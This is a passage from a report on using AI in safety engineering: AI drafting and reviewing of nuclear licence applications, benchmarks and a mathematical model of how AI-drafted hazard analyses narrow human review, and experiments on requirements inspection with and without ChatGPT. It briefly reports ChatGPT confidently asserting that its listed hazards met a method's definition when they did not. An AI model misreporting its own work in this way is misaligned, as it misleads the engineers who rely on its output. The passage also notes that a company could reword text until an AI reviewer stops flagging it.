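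A plant could check the software by having engineers screen a random sample of the automated reports without seeing the software's decisions. If they found no serious misclassification among 300 reports, the plant could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below about 1 percent, which would still allow up to about 330 serious mistakes in 33,000 automated reports. Because serious problems are rare, the plant should also submit some reports known to be serious and see whether the software sends them to a person.

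### AI on both sides of the review

The NRC uses AI too. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* quotes Nicholas Buggs, the commission's chief enterprise architect, on its use of AI in general. He said that subject matter experts were involved the whole time and that staff were "always validating, always looking at the outputs". If AI also helps to assess licence applications, one AI may summarise or check what another has written, with people overseeing each side.

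The commission would still make its own decision, but its legal independence doesn't guarantee that its reviewers will notice mistakes that a company's reviewers missed. Companies and the NRC could use the same model, or different models trained on the same documents. Gordian had access to the NRC's document database. Oak Ridge National Laboratory says that the FERMI models, which it developed with Atomic Canyon, learned the industry's vocabulary from the more than 53 million pages in that database. The NRC would have good reason to use the database for its own tool as well.

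Checks by both the company and the NRC can miss an error if they rely on the same bad precedent. Suppose many past applications assumed that operators respond to an alarm within a certain time, and that this assumption is wrong for a new reactor. The company's AI copies the assumption from similar applications, and the NRC's AI doesn't flag it because it is consistent with them. The human reviewer, who has 208 pages to read and a list of other problems from the NRC's AI, may take the absence of a warning as reassurance.

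Tan's warning about correlated errors between language models applies here even if the company and the regulator buy their models from different suppliers. The two models may also be too similar to satisfy the aviation rule for tools that check each other.

The department wants a reviewing agent to compare AI-generated documents with NRC guidance and confirm that they are ready to submit. If the reviewing agent misinterprets a rule in the same way as Gordian, it will approve the error. If the NRC later used a similar agent, a company could revise its text until the agent stopped flagging it, without fixing the underlying safety problem.

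The NRC's role in the demonstration is also unclear. FedScoop lists it among the collaborators, but the department's announcement doesn't. The team is pursuing an NRC working group on AI-assisted licensing. A regulator can learn how a tool fails by taking part in a trial, but staff who helped develop the drafting method might find it harder to question it in a real application.

The NRC could keep its reviews more independent by having reviewers identify the main hazards and expected limits from the design data before they read the application or an AI summary of it. For important values, reviewers could run their own calculations with conventional software. Applicants could disclose which passages an AI wrote and which model they used, so that the NRC could avoid relying on the same one. These steps take time, and *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing* (Nuclear News, 2025) reports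 that the US now allows at most 18 months for licensing a commercial reactor design. If AI drafts make applications arrive faster while that limit stays the same, the NRC will need more reviewers or have less time for each application.

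## AI-drafted hazard analysis: a model of what reviewers overlook

A reviewer can compare a converted licence chapter with the safety analysis behind it, but a new hazard analysis has no original to compare with, because its purpose is to find dangers that nobody has listed yet. If an AI drafts the analysis and leaves out a hazard, the reviewer sees nothing to reject, and engineers may never write a safety requirement for that hazard. Several studies measure the quality of AI-drafted entries, but there is much less evidence on whether reviewers notice the missing ones. The most detailed account of that problem is a mathematical model with assumed values.

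### How well current models draft

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on hazard analyses from industrial car projects. Under ISO 26262, engineers take a malfunction and work out how it could hurt people in different driving situations. They rate each situation for exposure (how often cars are in it), severity (how badly people could be hurt) and controllability (how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm). A fixed table in the standard converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. Situations below level A are labelled QM (quality management), meaning ordinary quality procedures are enough.

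The benchmark contains 3,000 cases from workshops of certified safety engineers. Every case concerns the same malfunction, a car that produces drive force or torque when it shouldn't, but the road, weather, speeds and positions of other road users vary. Two engineers checked each case and agreed on about 90 percent of the annotations, and a senior colleague settled the rest. Wu and colleagues kept 1,000 cases for testing and showed the models three similar worked cases with each question.

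In the first task, the models described the dangerous event, the resulting hazard and the people at risk. An AI judge compared their answers with the engineers', and its scores closely tracked those of certified engineers on a sample of 180. When the models answered directly, all nine scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for identifying the people at risk. Telling them to write out their reasoning first lowered the score for seven of them, in one case to 0.68. The best score for the chain of events that leads to the harm was only 0.20.

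That low score fits poorly with Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the models often write plausible hazard narratives, but a plausible answer can still leave out something important. In one case, the engineers described a car that surges forward on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote about a straight road and omitted the distance. However, the scenario printed in the paper doesn't include a slope either, so some of the lost points may reflect details that only the engineers knew.

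In the second task, the models rated the risk. Wu and colleagues also wrote a simple program that rated each case from a few of its fields. For example, it gave the highest severity to any case with a pedestrian or cyclist and otherwise based severity on the difference in speed. The table compares the models with this program using macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1 and gives rare ratings as much weight as common ones. The last column covers 18 setups because each model again answered with and without the instruction to write out its reasoning.

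| Rating | Best model | Simple program | Setups the program beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exposure** | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0 of 18 |
| **Severity** | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 of 18 |
| **Controllability** | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 of 18 |
| **ASIL** | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 of 18 |

The most dangerous mistake is to label a case QM when it needs an ASIL, because the project may then drop the safety requirements that come with an ASIL. The models did this in 14.9 percent of the cases that engineers had rated A, B or C. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41.0 percent. An engineer who asks for the reasoning to check it may therefore get a worse rating with a longer argument for it.

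Rating a hazard too high costs money. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres in front of a car that is already slowing down. The engineers judged the situation easy to control and arrived at ASIL B. The model rated it hard to control, which raised the result to ASIL D even though its other two ratings were correct.

SAFARI doesn't show how many hazards a model would find on its own, because each question already names the malfunction and the hazard at vehicle level. Earlier studies mostly don't show this either. In a 2024 study by Charalampidou and colleagues, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote for an analysis using the STPA method. In *Using ChatGPT to do STPA* (2024), Thomas gave ChatGPT the method's handbook and asked it to analyse a generic satellite. The hazards it listed didn't meet the handbook's definition, despite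 confident statements in its answers that they did.

A year later, *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reported better results from GPT-4o on an aircraft braking system. Annotators judged 39 of its 50 unsafe control actions correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 incorrect. They also approved 49 of 50 loss scenarios, which describe how a loss could come about. But 22 of those scenarios concerned hazards in the prompt that came from other systems, such as a satellite being unable to collect scientific data. Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend these scenarios as valid, but the scenarios would be of little use to a brake designer. The braking example also came from a public handbook that the model may have seen in training.

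Results also vary with the method. Process plants use a method called HAZOP to examine deviations such as too much flow or too little pressure. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues had four models analyse a diagram of pipes and instruments. Only 19 to 37 percent of the models' scenarios were valid.

These percentages describe only the entries that the AI wrote, so a draft could contain 50 correct entries and still miss a fatal hazard. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers on language models in safety engineering and lists missed rare hazards among the recurring problems, along with generic and duplicate entries.

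### Four ways a draft can narrow a review

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) offers a theory of why reviewers might not fill these gaps. Siddique, an independent researcher, argues that reading an AI draft makes reviewers less likely to think of some hazards. The name refers to areas where AI is weak, such as experience of how systems fail in use, which the draft leads reviewers to neglect too.

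Suppose an AI drafts a list of twenty hazards for the mock pump from the earlier sections, which has a button for extra doses. The list includes excess flow, air in the line, a blocked tube and a dead battery, and every hazard on it starts with a part that fails. The draft doesn't mention a visitor who presses the button for a sleeping patient, which can cause an overdose even when every part of the pump works as designed.

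Siddique describes four mechanisms that could stop the reviewer from adding the visitor:

- **Framing.** The draft is organised around failing parts, so the reviewer looks for more failing parts.
- **Attention.** Checking twenty entries is a limited job with visible progress, while a search for missing ones has no obvious end. The reviewer spends most of the time checking.
- **Doubt about one's own findings.** The reviewer does think of the visitor but wonders why an AI trained on so many documents didn't list it. Perhaps visitors are the hospital's responsibility. The reviewer leaves the hazard out.
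- **Compressed time.** A manager who has seen the draft appear in minutes cuts the time for the analysis from 40 hours to 24.

Software can prevent some omissions. The STPA tool that Tetteh and colleagues built creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and the model has to fill each slot or justify leaving it empty. Under the tool's written principles, the model should also disclose the limits of its analysis, ask for missing information and invite the engineer to challenge it. But the slots depend on the list of controllers, so if the model lists the patient and the nurse but not the visitor, there will be no slot for the visitor's button press.

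### The formula for a single reviewer

Siddique turns the mechanisms into numbers between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the mechanism does no harm:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| **Q** | Share of all real hazards that the finished analysis contains | Result |
| **q_h** | Share that one engineer would find without AI | 0.85 |
| **q_AI** | Share that the AI's draft contains | 0.65 |
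| **α_frame** | Share of possible hazards still within the reviewer's reach after reading the draft | 0.8 |
| **β** | Share of effort left for finding new hazards | 0.3 |
| **η_disagree** | Share of their own findings that reviewers keep when the draft lacks them | 0.7 |
| **α** | α_frame × β × η_disagree | 0.168 |
| **γ** | Share of the usual time still available | 0.6 |

If one person reviews the draft, then

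Q = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × α × γ × q_h.

The first term is what the AI found, and the rest is what the reviewer adds. With the example values, Q = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85, or 0.68.

Suppose the pump has 100 real hazards, and the AI lists 65 of them and misses 35. An engineer who searched for those 35 as well as they would without a draft would find about 30, for a total of 95. The reviewer in Siddique's model finds only 3, for a total of 68, which is 17 fewer than the 85 the engineer would have found without any AI. The attention factor lowers the reviewer's count the most because, at 0.3, it is by far the smallest of the four factors.

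### Three other arrangements

Siddique calls this arrangement, in which the AI drafts and people review, the default in current research and practice. Fraunhofer IESE's *Unlocking Automotive Safety* describes LASAR, a tool that works this way for car projects. It sorts driving situations into relevant and irrelevant, and proposes risk ratings with reasons, which engineers review, modify or approve. Engineers reported more confidence in the quality of their analyses, but the article gives no error rates.

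Siddique compares the default with three alternatives that change who sees what, and when.

**Independent analyses.** Several engineers and the AI each analyse the system without seeing the others' work, and a lead analyst merges the results. The draft can't influence the engineers because they haven't read it. With k engineers,

Q = 1 − ρ × s − (1 − ρ) × (1 − q_h)^k × (1 − q_AI),

where ρ expresses how strongly the analysts' misses are correlated and s is the probability of a blind spot they all share. Siddique sets ρ at 0.3, s at 0.4 and k at 3, which gives 0.88.

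**AI for auxiliary tasks only.** Engineers find and judge the hazards, while the AI formats tables, fills in templates and checks references to standards. The risk is that someone mistakes a safety judgement for clerical work and gives it to the AI. If this happens with probability ε and affects a share δ of the hazards, then

Q = q_h × (1 − ε × δ).

Siddique assumes that the project saves 30 percent of the time it spends on auxiliary work. With ε at 0.03 and δ at 0.5, Q is 0.84. If ε rises to 0.15, Q falls to about 0.79.

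**Human drafts first.** An engineer completes an analysis alone and then asks the AI what is missing. Here

Q = q_h + (1 − q_h) × a × (1 − r) × q_AI,

where a is the share of the AI's valid suggestions that the engineer accepts, and r is how far the engineer's draft limits what the AI looks for. With a at 0.7 and r at 0.3, the result is 0.90, the highest of the four.

In the pump example, an engineer who drafts first may well list the visitor, because they haven't seen a list of failing parts. The AI might then add a nurse who loads a syringe of the wrong concentration. The engineer would approve or reject each suggestion as a separate edit to an analysis they already know, instead of as one entry in a long, unfamiliar draft. This saves little or no drafting time, though, because the engineer still does the whole analysis.

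### How far the numbers can be trusted

Siddique acknowledges that the four factors are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The values 0.85 and 0.65 are also assumptions. A study Siddique cites found useful information in 64 percent of a language model's answers about hazards, but this doesn't mean the model found 64 percent of the hazards.

The main conclusion also holds with milder factors than these. If the AI finds 65 percent of the hazards and an engineer working alone finds 85 percent, the reviewed draft is worse than the engineer's own analysis whenever α × γ is below about 0.67. Four mechanisms that each reduced the reviewer's chance of finding a missed hazard by only a tenth would bring α × γ to 0.66.

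The formula also assumes that an engineer finds hazards at a constant rate, although people usually find the obvious ones early. Suppose instead that the engineer finds hazards quickly at first and then more and more slowly, and has found 85 percent of them by the end of the full time. A reviewer who spends 18 percent of that time searching (0.3 × 0.6) would then find about 29 percent, rather than the 15 percent that Siddique's formula implies. Q would rise from 0.68 to 0.71, which is still well below 0.85.

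A better AI would change the result. Since the reviewer can only add to the draft in this model, Q is never lower than q_AI. An AI that found 90 percent of the hazards would beat the engineer even if the reviewer contributed nothing. The question for a project is therefore how good the AI has to be, and Siddique's answer contains an error. The paper states that AI-first drafting preserves quality once q_AI reaches 0.74. Its own condition is

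q_AI ≥ q_h × (1 − α × γ) / (1 − α × γ × q_h),

which gives 0.84 with the example values. At 0.74, the formula for Q yields only 0.76. A project that relied on the published threshold could adopt an AI that made its analyses worse.

The main comparison, 0.68 against 0.88, is also uneven because it compares one reviewer of an AI draft with three independent analysts. Three reviewers of the draft would reach about 0.73, which cuts the independent analysts' lead from 20 points to 15. The AI contributes almost nothing to that lead, since the result for three independent analysts still rounds to 0.88 when q_AI is set to zero.

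With a single engineer, the formula for independent analyses gives 0.84, slightly less than the 0.85 the same engineer would find without AI. This can't be right, because Siddique defines the final analysis as containing everything that the engineer or the AI found, so it can't have fewer hazards than the engineer's list alone. The formula seems to subtract the shared blind spot from the 0.85, which already accounts for everything the engineer misses.

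Time affects the ranking even more. Siddique assumes that a project with an AI draft gets 60 percent of the usual time. Siddique also suggests 85 percent for independent analyses, but the calculation omits this figure. The formula for human-first drafting omits γ, although the definition of that arrangement includes it. In the following table, every arrangement has one engineer and the same amount of time. In the right-hand column, q_h falls to 0.6 × 0.85, or 0.51, as Siddique's account of compressed time implies.

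| Arrangement | Full time | 60 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineer without AI** | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| **AI drafts first** | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| **Independent analyses** | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| **AI for auxiliary tasks only** | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| **Human drafts first** | 0.90 | 0.67 |

When engineers have the full time for the analysis, human-first drafting is best and AI-first drafting is clearly worst. When they have only 60 percent of that time, AI-first drafting does slightly better than human-first drafting and much better than working without AI. The model therefore supports a narrower claim than Siddique makes. An AI draft does harm if it replaces a thorough analysis, but it may help a project that would never have had time for one.

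The model also leaves out false hazards. If only a quarter of the AI's entries were valid, within the range Lee and colleagues found, a draft with 65 real hazards would contain 260 entries. The reviewer would have to remove 195 false entries and might delete some real hazards by mistake, but in the formula reviewers keep every correct entry. Q also gives every hazard equal weight, so missing an overdose counts the same as missing a scratch. If AI drafts tend to miss rare and severe hazards, as the papers in Gangopadhyay and colleagues' review suggest, Q overstates the drafts' quality.

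Finally, the formula assumes that an engineer working without a draft would find 85 percent of the hazards the AI missed, the same share as for hazards in general. Some of those hazards are probably hard for people to find too. If so, the total of 95 for an ideal reviewer and the contribution of any real reviewer are both too high.

### Evidence for the mechanisms

Research on automation bias supports the direction of these effects but not their size. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article about hiring decisions, quotes a definition that separates omission errors, in which people overlook what the system missed, from commission errors, in which they follow its wrong advice. Missing the visitor is an omission error, and accepting QM for a case that needs ASIL C is a commission error. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues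 also study missing advice separately from incorrect advice, and they link missing advice to complacency, meaning too little monitoring of a system that usually works.

The evidence is strongest for attention and time. Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review of earlier experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Checking the AI's entries and searching for new hazards compete in a similar way, though the experiments didn't involve document review. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* adds that complacency and automation bias both tend to increase under a high workload. A shorter deadline may therefore do more damage than the lost hours alone would suggest.

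Reviewers may still overlook errors in a visibly poor draft. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable. But even at low reliability, they detected fewer errors than people doing the task by hand.

Reassuring output may be especially risky. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians may stop looking for further evidence once they have advice from an automated system, and the effect is reportedly strongest when the system classifies a case as normal. The closest equivalents in a hazard analysis are a QM rating and an entry marked "not applicable". Approvers could reasonably scrutinize such entries more than alarming ones.

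There is less direct evidence that engineers discard their own findings because an AI didn't list them. Siddique relies mainly on a study by Bansal and colleagues in which people with a mistaken idea of an AI's abilities worked less well with it. This result would explain misplaced trust but doesn't show that experienced safety engineers drop three in ten of their own findings.

The case for having people decide first rests largely on an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI offered suggestions, some of them wrong. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once, and some of these also saw how confident the AI was when it was unsure. Others worked with one of three designs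 meant to make them think:

- They made their own choice, then saw the AI's answer and could change their mind.
- They waited 30 seconds for the AI's answer.
- They saw the AI's answer only if they clicked a button.

Taken together, these three designs reduced overreliance on the AI compared with the designs that showed the suggestion immediately, but participants still followed wrong suggestions in cases where they would have chosen better without help. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that introduced such a design could expect complaints from its reviewers even if it was working.

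Siddique cites this result in support of independent analyses, but the task differed from hazard analysis. Participants chose from lists of about ten ingredients, and the AI's mistake was a wrong answer they could see. They never had to think of an ingredient that wasn't listed. They were also online workers without special training. The experiment is good evidence that the order of work can reduce commission errors, but much weaker evidence about overlooked hazards.

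Two other studies suggest that whether AI helps can depend on how people work with it. In a field experiment with 758 consultants, which Siddique cites, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of using ChatGPT for STPA on an automatic emergency brake and a system that manages electricity demand. ChatGPT was inadequate without experts, but when experts interacted with it more, the results could be better than those of experts alone. The study used an early model on two systems, so it shows at most that a draft doesn't have to make its reviewers perform worse.

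### Qualifying the workflow instead of the tool

Siddique concludes that safety standards should qualify the whole workflow, including the people in it. Existing rules are based on whether a tool's output is wrong and whether somebody would notice. According to Siddique, a hazard list with correct entries but one missing hazard doesn't count as a malfunction under these rules, even if it makes the reviewer less likely to think of the missing hazard.

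This criticism is partly unfair to ISO 26262, because the standard already takes the workflow into account. The same AI assistant can receive a different tool confidence level depending on how carefully people check its work. But the standard treats the reviewer's ability as independent of the tool. A project could cite its engineers' normal success rate, say 85 percent of hazards found, as evidence that they would catch omissions in an AI draft. If Siddique is right, reading the draft would reduce their ability to find hazards, so the project would have to test its reviewers with the draft in front of them.

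Two finished hazard analyses can look identical even if one records an engineer's own thinking and the other an AI's list with light editing. Siddique would therefore have independent assessors ask three things:

- Which arrangement did the project use for each part of the analysis?
- If the AI drafted first, what evidence shows that it finds enough hazards on comparable tasks?
- Which hazards came from the AI, and did a person do more than edit them?

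A provenance record could resolve much of this if it also stored the order of events. For human-first drafting, the document system could require the engineer to submit a finished list before displaying the AI's suggestions. The time stamps would then show that the engineer's list came first, but not whether the engineer had consulted another AI beforehand.

Siddique also wants projects to choose an arrangement for each activity. An AI might format the tables and check references throughout, while engineers draft first whenever they look for new hazards. The boundary between these tasks needs its own review. SAFARI shows how often models get severity ratings wrong, even though choosing one from a menu may look like filling in a form. Deciding how much time to allow for the analysis would also become a safety decision, and a manager who wanted to shorten that time would have to show that quality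 didn't fall below what engineers achieve without AI.

### What researchers would have to measure

None of this can serve as a formal qualification until measured values replace the assumed ones. Siddique calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers analyse hazards under each arrangement while researchers record how the engineers divide their effort, which findings they keep and how many hazards they discover independently.

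One such study could start with a system that several experts have already analysed thoroughly. Suppose they found 40 hazards and an AI's draft contains 26 of them, so q_AI is 0.65. One group of engineers would analyse the system without the draft and another group with it. Researchers would then compare the groups only on the 14 hazards the AI missed. If engineers without the draft find an average of 9 of the 14 and engineers with it find an average of 3, the draft and any change in deadline have cut the discovery rate to a third. This ratio measures α × γ directly, without assuming that hazards the AI missed are no harder to find than others, because both groups are compared on the same 14.

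Giving both groups the same amount of time would isolate α. To separate its parts, researchers could log how long people spend on checking and on searching, and ask them to note every hazard they consider, including those they later discard. A discarded note about the visitor would suggest doubt, while no note at all would point to framing or a lack of time.

Gangopadhyay and colleagues also propose measuring correctness, duplicates, unsupported claims and reviewing effort, which would cover the false hazards that Siddique leaves out. They recommend non-public or newly built case studies, because published examples may be in a model's training data. Their proposal concerns medical devices, where the necessary evidence is often confidential, so manufacturers would have to cooperate.

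The total number of hazards is the hardest quantity to establish. Siddique points out that five experienced engineers can produce five different fault trees for the same system, and that some failures are discovered only through accidents. SAFARI's engineers agreed on about 90 percent of their annotations, but they were describing and rating situations already defined for them. A panel that has to find the hazards itself will probably agree less and will miss some of them. Researchers can still use the panel's list to compare arrangements, but a measured Q of 0.90 would mean 90 percent of only the hazards the panel found.

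## A requirements inspection experiment with and without ChatGPT

*Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026) measured how ChatGPT affects reviewers by having the same people check requirements with and without it. The experiment differs importantly from an approval gate in that the researchers supplied the requirements and ChatGPT only advised the people who checked them.

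### Two video games and nine kinds of flaw

The inspectors were 34 bachelor's students of computer engineering at the University of Florence. After a lesson on inspecting requirements and writing prompts, they inspected the specifications of two video games, one week apart. The first, for Arkanoid, had 40 requirements and 21 flaws. The second, for Snake, had 39 requirements and 19 flaws. No requirement had more than one flaw, and each flaw belonged to one of nine types:

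- **Wording:** subjective language, optional parts such as "if possible", and weak verbs such as "may"
- **Sentence structure:** unclear pronouns, passive voice that hides who acts, and negative phrases
- **Meaning:** logical contradictions, numbers that disagree, and ambiguities

The students also rated the severity of each flaw they found, since not every flaw does harm. In one Snake requirement, the body grows by one block for each block of food, which conflicts with a number elsewhere. Broccia and colleagues counted this as harmful because a programmer could build the wrong game. Another requirement is that the snake "must not collide" with the sides of the board. They counted this negative phrase as harmless because everyone will understand it. One researcher inserted the flaws, two others inspected the documents independently, and the three settled the answer key by discussion.

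The experiment used a crossover design, so every student worked both with and without ChatGPT. Seventeen students inspected Arkanoid without ChatGPT and then Snake with it, while the other seventeen used ChatGPT first. The researchers balanced the two groups by the students' self-rated experience with inspections and language models. The sessions had no time limit and took place in May 2025, when the students had access to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through ChatGPT.

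### What an F1 score hides

Broccia and colleagues scored the students with F1, the measure that Shoaib and colleagues used for their models. It combines precision, the share of an inspector's marks that are real flaws, with recall, the share of the real flaws that the inspector marked:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a specification has 20 flaws. Anna marks 16 passages, and 12 of them are real flaws. Her precision is 12/16, or 0.75, and her recall is 12/20, or 0.60, so her F1 is 0.67. Ben marks 25 passages, and 15 are real flaws. His precision is 0.60 and his recall is 0.75, so his F1 is also 0.67.

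Ben would be the better reviewer at an approval gate because he missed five flaws to Anna's eight, and his extra false alarms mostly waste time. A lower F1 can therefore mean more missed flaws, more false alarms or both, and the published results don't report the two separately.

The researchers calculated F1 for each type of flaw and averaged the nine results. Each document had about 20 flaws, or about two of each type. An inspector who finds one of the two and raises no false alarms scores 0.67 for that type instead of 1, which lowers the average by about 4 points out of 100. A difference of 8 points therefore corresponds to roughly two flaws per document.

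### Lower scores with ChatGPT, but not decisively

The students' F1 score for detecting flaws was about 8 percent lower with ChatGPT. They took about the same time and rated severity equally well with and without it. The severity score covered only flaws that a student had found, so it doesn't make up for the ones they missed.

The evidence for the drop is weaker than the paper's conclusions suggest. Broccia and colleagues give each average a 95 percent credibility interval, a range that contains the true value with 95 percent probability under their statistical model. The intervals for working with and without ChatGPT overlap. Two averages can differ even if their intervals overlap, but the researchers cite the same kind of overlap as a reason to conclude that ChatGPT did not affect the time taken. The experiment suggests that ChatGPT may have harmed detection but does not establish it,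 and it provides no evidence that ChatGPT helped.

Scores rose between the sessions. Students who began without ChatGPT improved by about 12 percent. Those who began with it improved by about 7 percent according to the paper's detailed results, or about 6 percent according to its summary. Broccia and colleagues suggest that starting with ChatGPT may keep novices from developing their own way of inspecting.

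This finding is the least secure. Every student inspected Arkanoid first, so part of the improvement may only mean that Snake was easier. The students who improved by 12 percent also switched to ChatGPT for the second session, while those who improved by 7 percent switched away from it. If these percentages were simple differences between average scores, students would have scored slightly higher with ChatGPT than without it, which contradicts the 8 percent drop. The figures must therefore be adjusted estimates from the statistical model. With only two groups and two sessions, the split between a learning effect and a ChatGPT effect depends on the model's assumptions.

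The cause of the lower scores is also uncertain. Broccia and colleagues think that students may have left part of the inspection to ChatGPT, which would fit the research on automation bias. If so, one might expect the heaviest users to score worst, but the number of requirements on which students reported using ChatGPT had no visible effect on their scores. That evidence is limited, because the reports were coarse and only half the inspections involved ChatGPT. Poor advice from ChatGPT could also explain the lower scores, and the paper doesn't report how well ChatGPT would have inspected the two specifications by itself.

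Students who took longer got lower scores, but this doesn't mean that reviewers should hurry. Broccia and colleagues didn't measure skill or motivation, and they suspect that the more able students were both faster and more accurate.

### How well the models judge requirements by themselves

A second paper, *Two Truths and A Lie* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of the advice a reviewer might receive. It tested ten models on 13 requirements for a robotic arm on the International Space Station, taken from a NASA design challenge. The models checked each requirement against seven INCOSE quality criteria and could also answer that it had no issues or that an issue fitted no category, which made 117 yes-or-no judgements per run. Three members of the research team had judged the same requirements and agreed on an answer key with about 30 issues.

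Each model repeated the task 100 times. The table gives results from the median run for seven of the ten:

| Model | Released | Real issues found | False alarms among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | May 2024 | 0% | 15% |
| **GPT-5** | August 2025 | 47% | 24% |
| **GPT-5.1** | November 2025 | 27% | 20% |
| **GPT-5.4** | March 2026 | 40% | 26% |
| **GPT-5.5** | April 2026 | 30% | 25% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | February 2026 | 27% | 20% |
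| **Claude Opus 4.7** | April 2026 | 33% | 11% |

(The abstract credits the 47 percent to an Anthropic model, but the detailed results show that it belongs to GPT-5.)

Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest false alarm rate in the table, at 11 percent. Because most of the 117 judgements concerned something that was fine, it still raised about ten false alarms, and it found about ten real issues. An engineer who followed up its warnings would find that about half were wrong, and would get no warning about roughly 20 other real issues.

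The results also varied by chance. Over 100 runs with the same instructions, Opus 4.7 found between 13 and 50 percent of the 30 issues, so one engineer might get a list with four of them and a colleague a list with fifteen. Lowering the temperature setting is supposed to make answers less random, but it did little to reduce such differences when Shefa and colleagues tried it on GPT-5.4.

Opus 4.7 missed issues most often where a safety reviewer most needs help. It never identified an unnecessary requirement. For the criterion "correct", which asks whether a requirement accurately represents its source, it missed a median of 89 percent of the issues. The mock pump's one-minute alarm, which contradicts its source passage, would fall under this criterion. The model did better with ambiguous wording, where it missed about half of the issues, but it also wrongly flagged a third of the unambiguous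 requirements.

Shefa and colleagues' test was small, with 13 requirements, and used one plain prompt without worked examples. The models did better on clearer mistakes. On 20 requirements that engineering students had written in a hurry for a device that fetches books, GPT-5 found 61 percent of the issues and raised false alarms on only 3 percent of the remaining judgements. *Automated Extraction and Cross-Document Analysis of Aerospace Project Requirements Using LLMs*, by Ben Slimene, Roa and colleagues, also reports better results, on 225 invented spacecraft requirements. Its leading models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.80. This measure averages the share of flawed requirements that a model flags and the share of sound ones that it leaves alone. By the same calculation, Opus 4.7 scores 0.61 on the robotic arm. But GPT-5 helped label the spacecraft requirements, which may have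 made the labels easier for other models to match.

In the median run, GPT-4o found none of the issues and still raised false alarms, which supports the idea that the Florence students received poor advice. The comparison is loose, because the students looked for simpler flaws, could ask follow-up questions and in some cases used GPT-4.1, which Shefa and colleagues didn't test.

### How much human inspectors missed before AI

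Poor results with AI help don't mean that people do well without it. Researchers used seeded errors to measure this long before ChatGPT.

In an early experiment, Martin and Tsai used a 22-page specification for railway traffic control with 99 inserted faults. *An Experimental Study of Fault Detection in User Requirements Documents* (Schneider, Martin and Tsai, 1992) repeated the test with nine independent teams and confirmed that formal inspections found few of the faults. *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method* (Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi) reports that teams of three final-year students, given six hours, found 35.1 percent of the faults on average, and that all nine teams together found 77.8 percent.

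Kantorowitz and colleagues got similar results with shorter documents. Teams of final-year students found an average of 36 percent of the faults in a specification for an automatic missile launcher, while teams of first-year students found 20 percent. One of the faults was a distance tolerance given in degrees instead of kilometres. On a two-page specification for a costume shop, teams with 40 minutes did about as well as teams with 20.

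Adding reviewers helps less when they miss the same faults. Together, the nine railway teams found 77.8 percent of the faults. They would have found 98 percent if each team had had an independent 35.1 percent chance of finding any given fault, but some faults were hard for every team. In one costume shop experiment, all seven teams missed the same three of the 18 faults.

Kantorowitz and colleagues give each fault its own probability of being found. In their model for final-year students, a single team has a 90 percent chance of finding the easiest fault. The chance falls linearly to zero over the easiest 80 percent of faults, and no number of teams will find the remaining 20 percent. One team finds 0.8 × 0.9 / 2, or 36 percent, of the faults. Two teams find about 50 percent and three about 58 percent. If each team had an independent 36 percent chance of finding every fault, the figures would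 be 59 and 74 percent. A project that adds a second approver to a gate should likewise not assume that each will catch what the other misses.

Professionals didn't do better in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*. Porter and Votta had 18 developers from Lucent Technologies and 48 graduate students inspect specifications for a car's cruise control and for a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator. The documents contained 26 and 42 known faults, all naturally occurring. The reviewers worked alone for up to two hours and then met in teams of three.

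| Method | Professionals | Students |
|---|---|---|
| **Free reading or a checklist** | 21% | 35% |
| **Scenarios** | 38% | 51% |

In this study's figures, students found more faults than professionals, but Kantorowitz and colleagues cite it as showing the opposite. There were only six professional teams, so the gap may partly be due to chance.

In the scenario method, each reviewer follows a set procedure to look for one class of fault, such as missing functions or inconsistent data types. Checklists were no better than free reading. The meetings didn't help either, because teams forgot or dropped about as many faults as they found there. At an approval gate, one reviewer might list every condition in the old text and find each in the new text, while another compares every number with its source. Porter and Votta's scenarios covered only about half the faults on the checklist, so a project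 would need enough scenarios to cover the mistakes that matter.

The instructions inspectors receive can matter as much as the inspection method. Kantorowitz and colleagues discarded one experiment because the instructor hadn't told the student inspectors to also look for missing information and functions. The students found few of these omissions. Reviewers of AI-proposed edits could miss omissions in a similar way if they are asked only whether a highlighted change is acceptable.

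### What carries over to an approval gate

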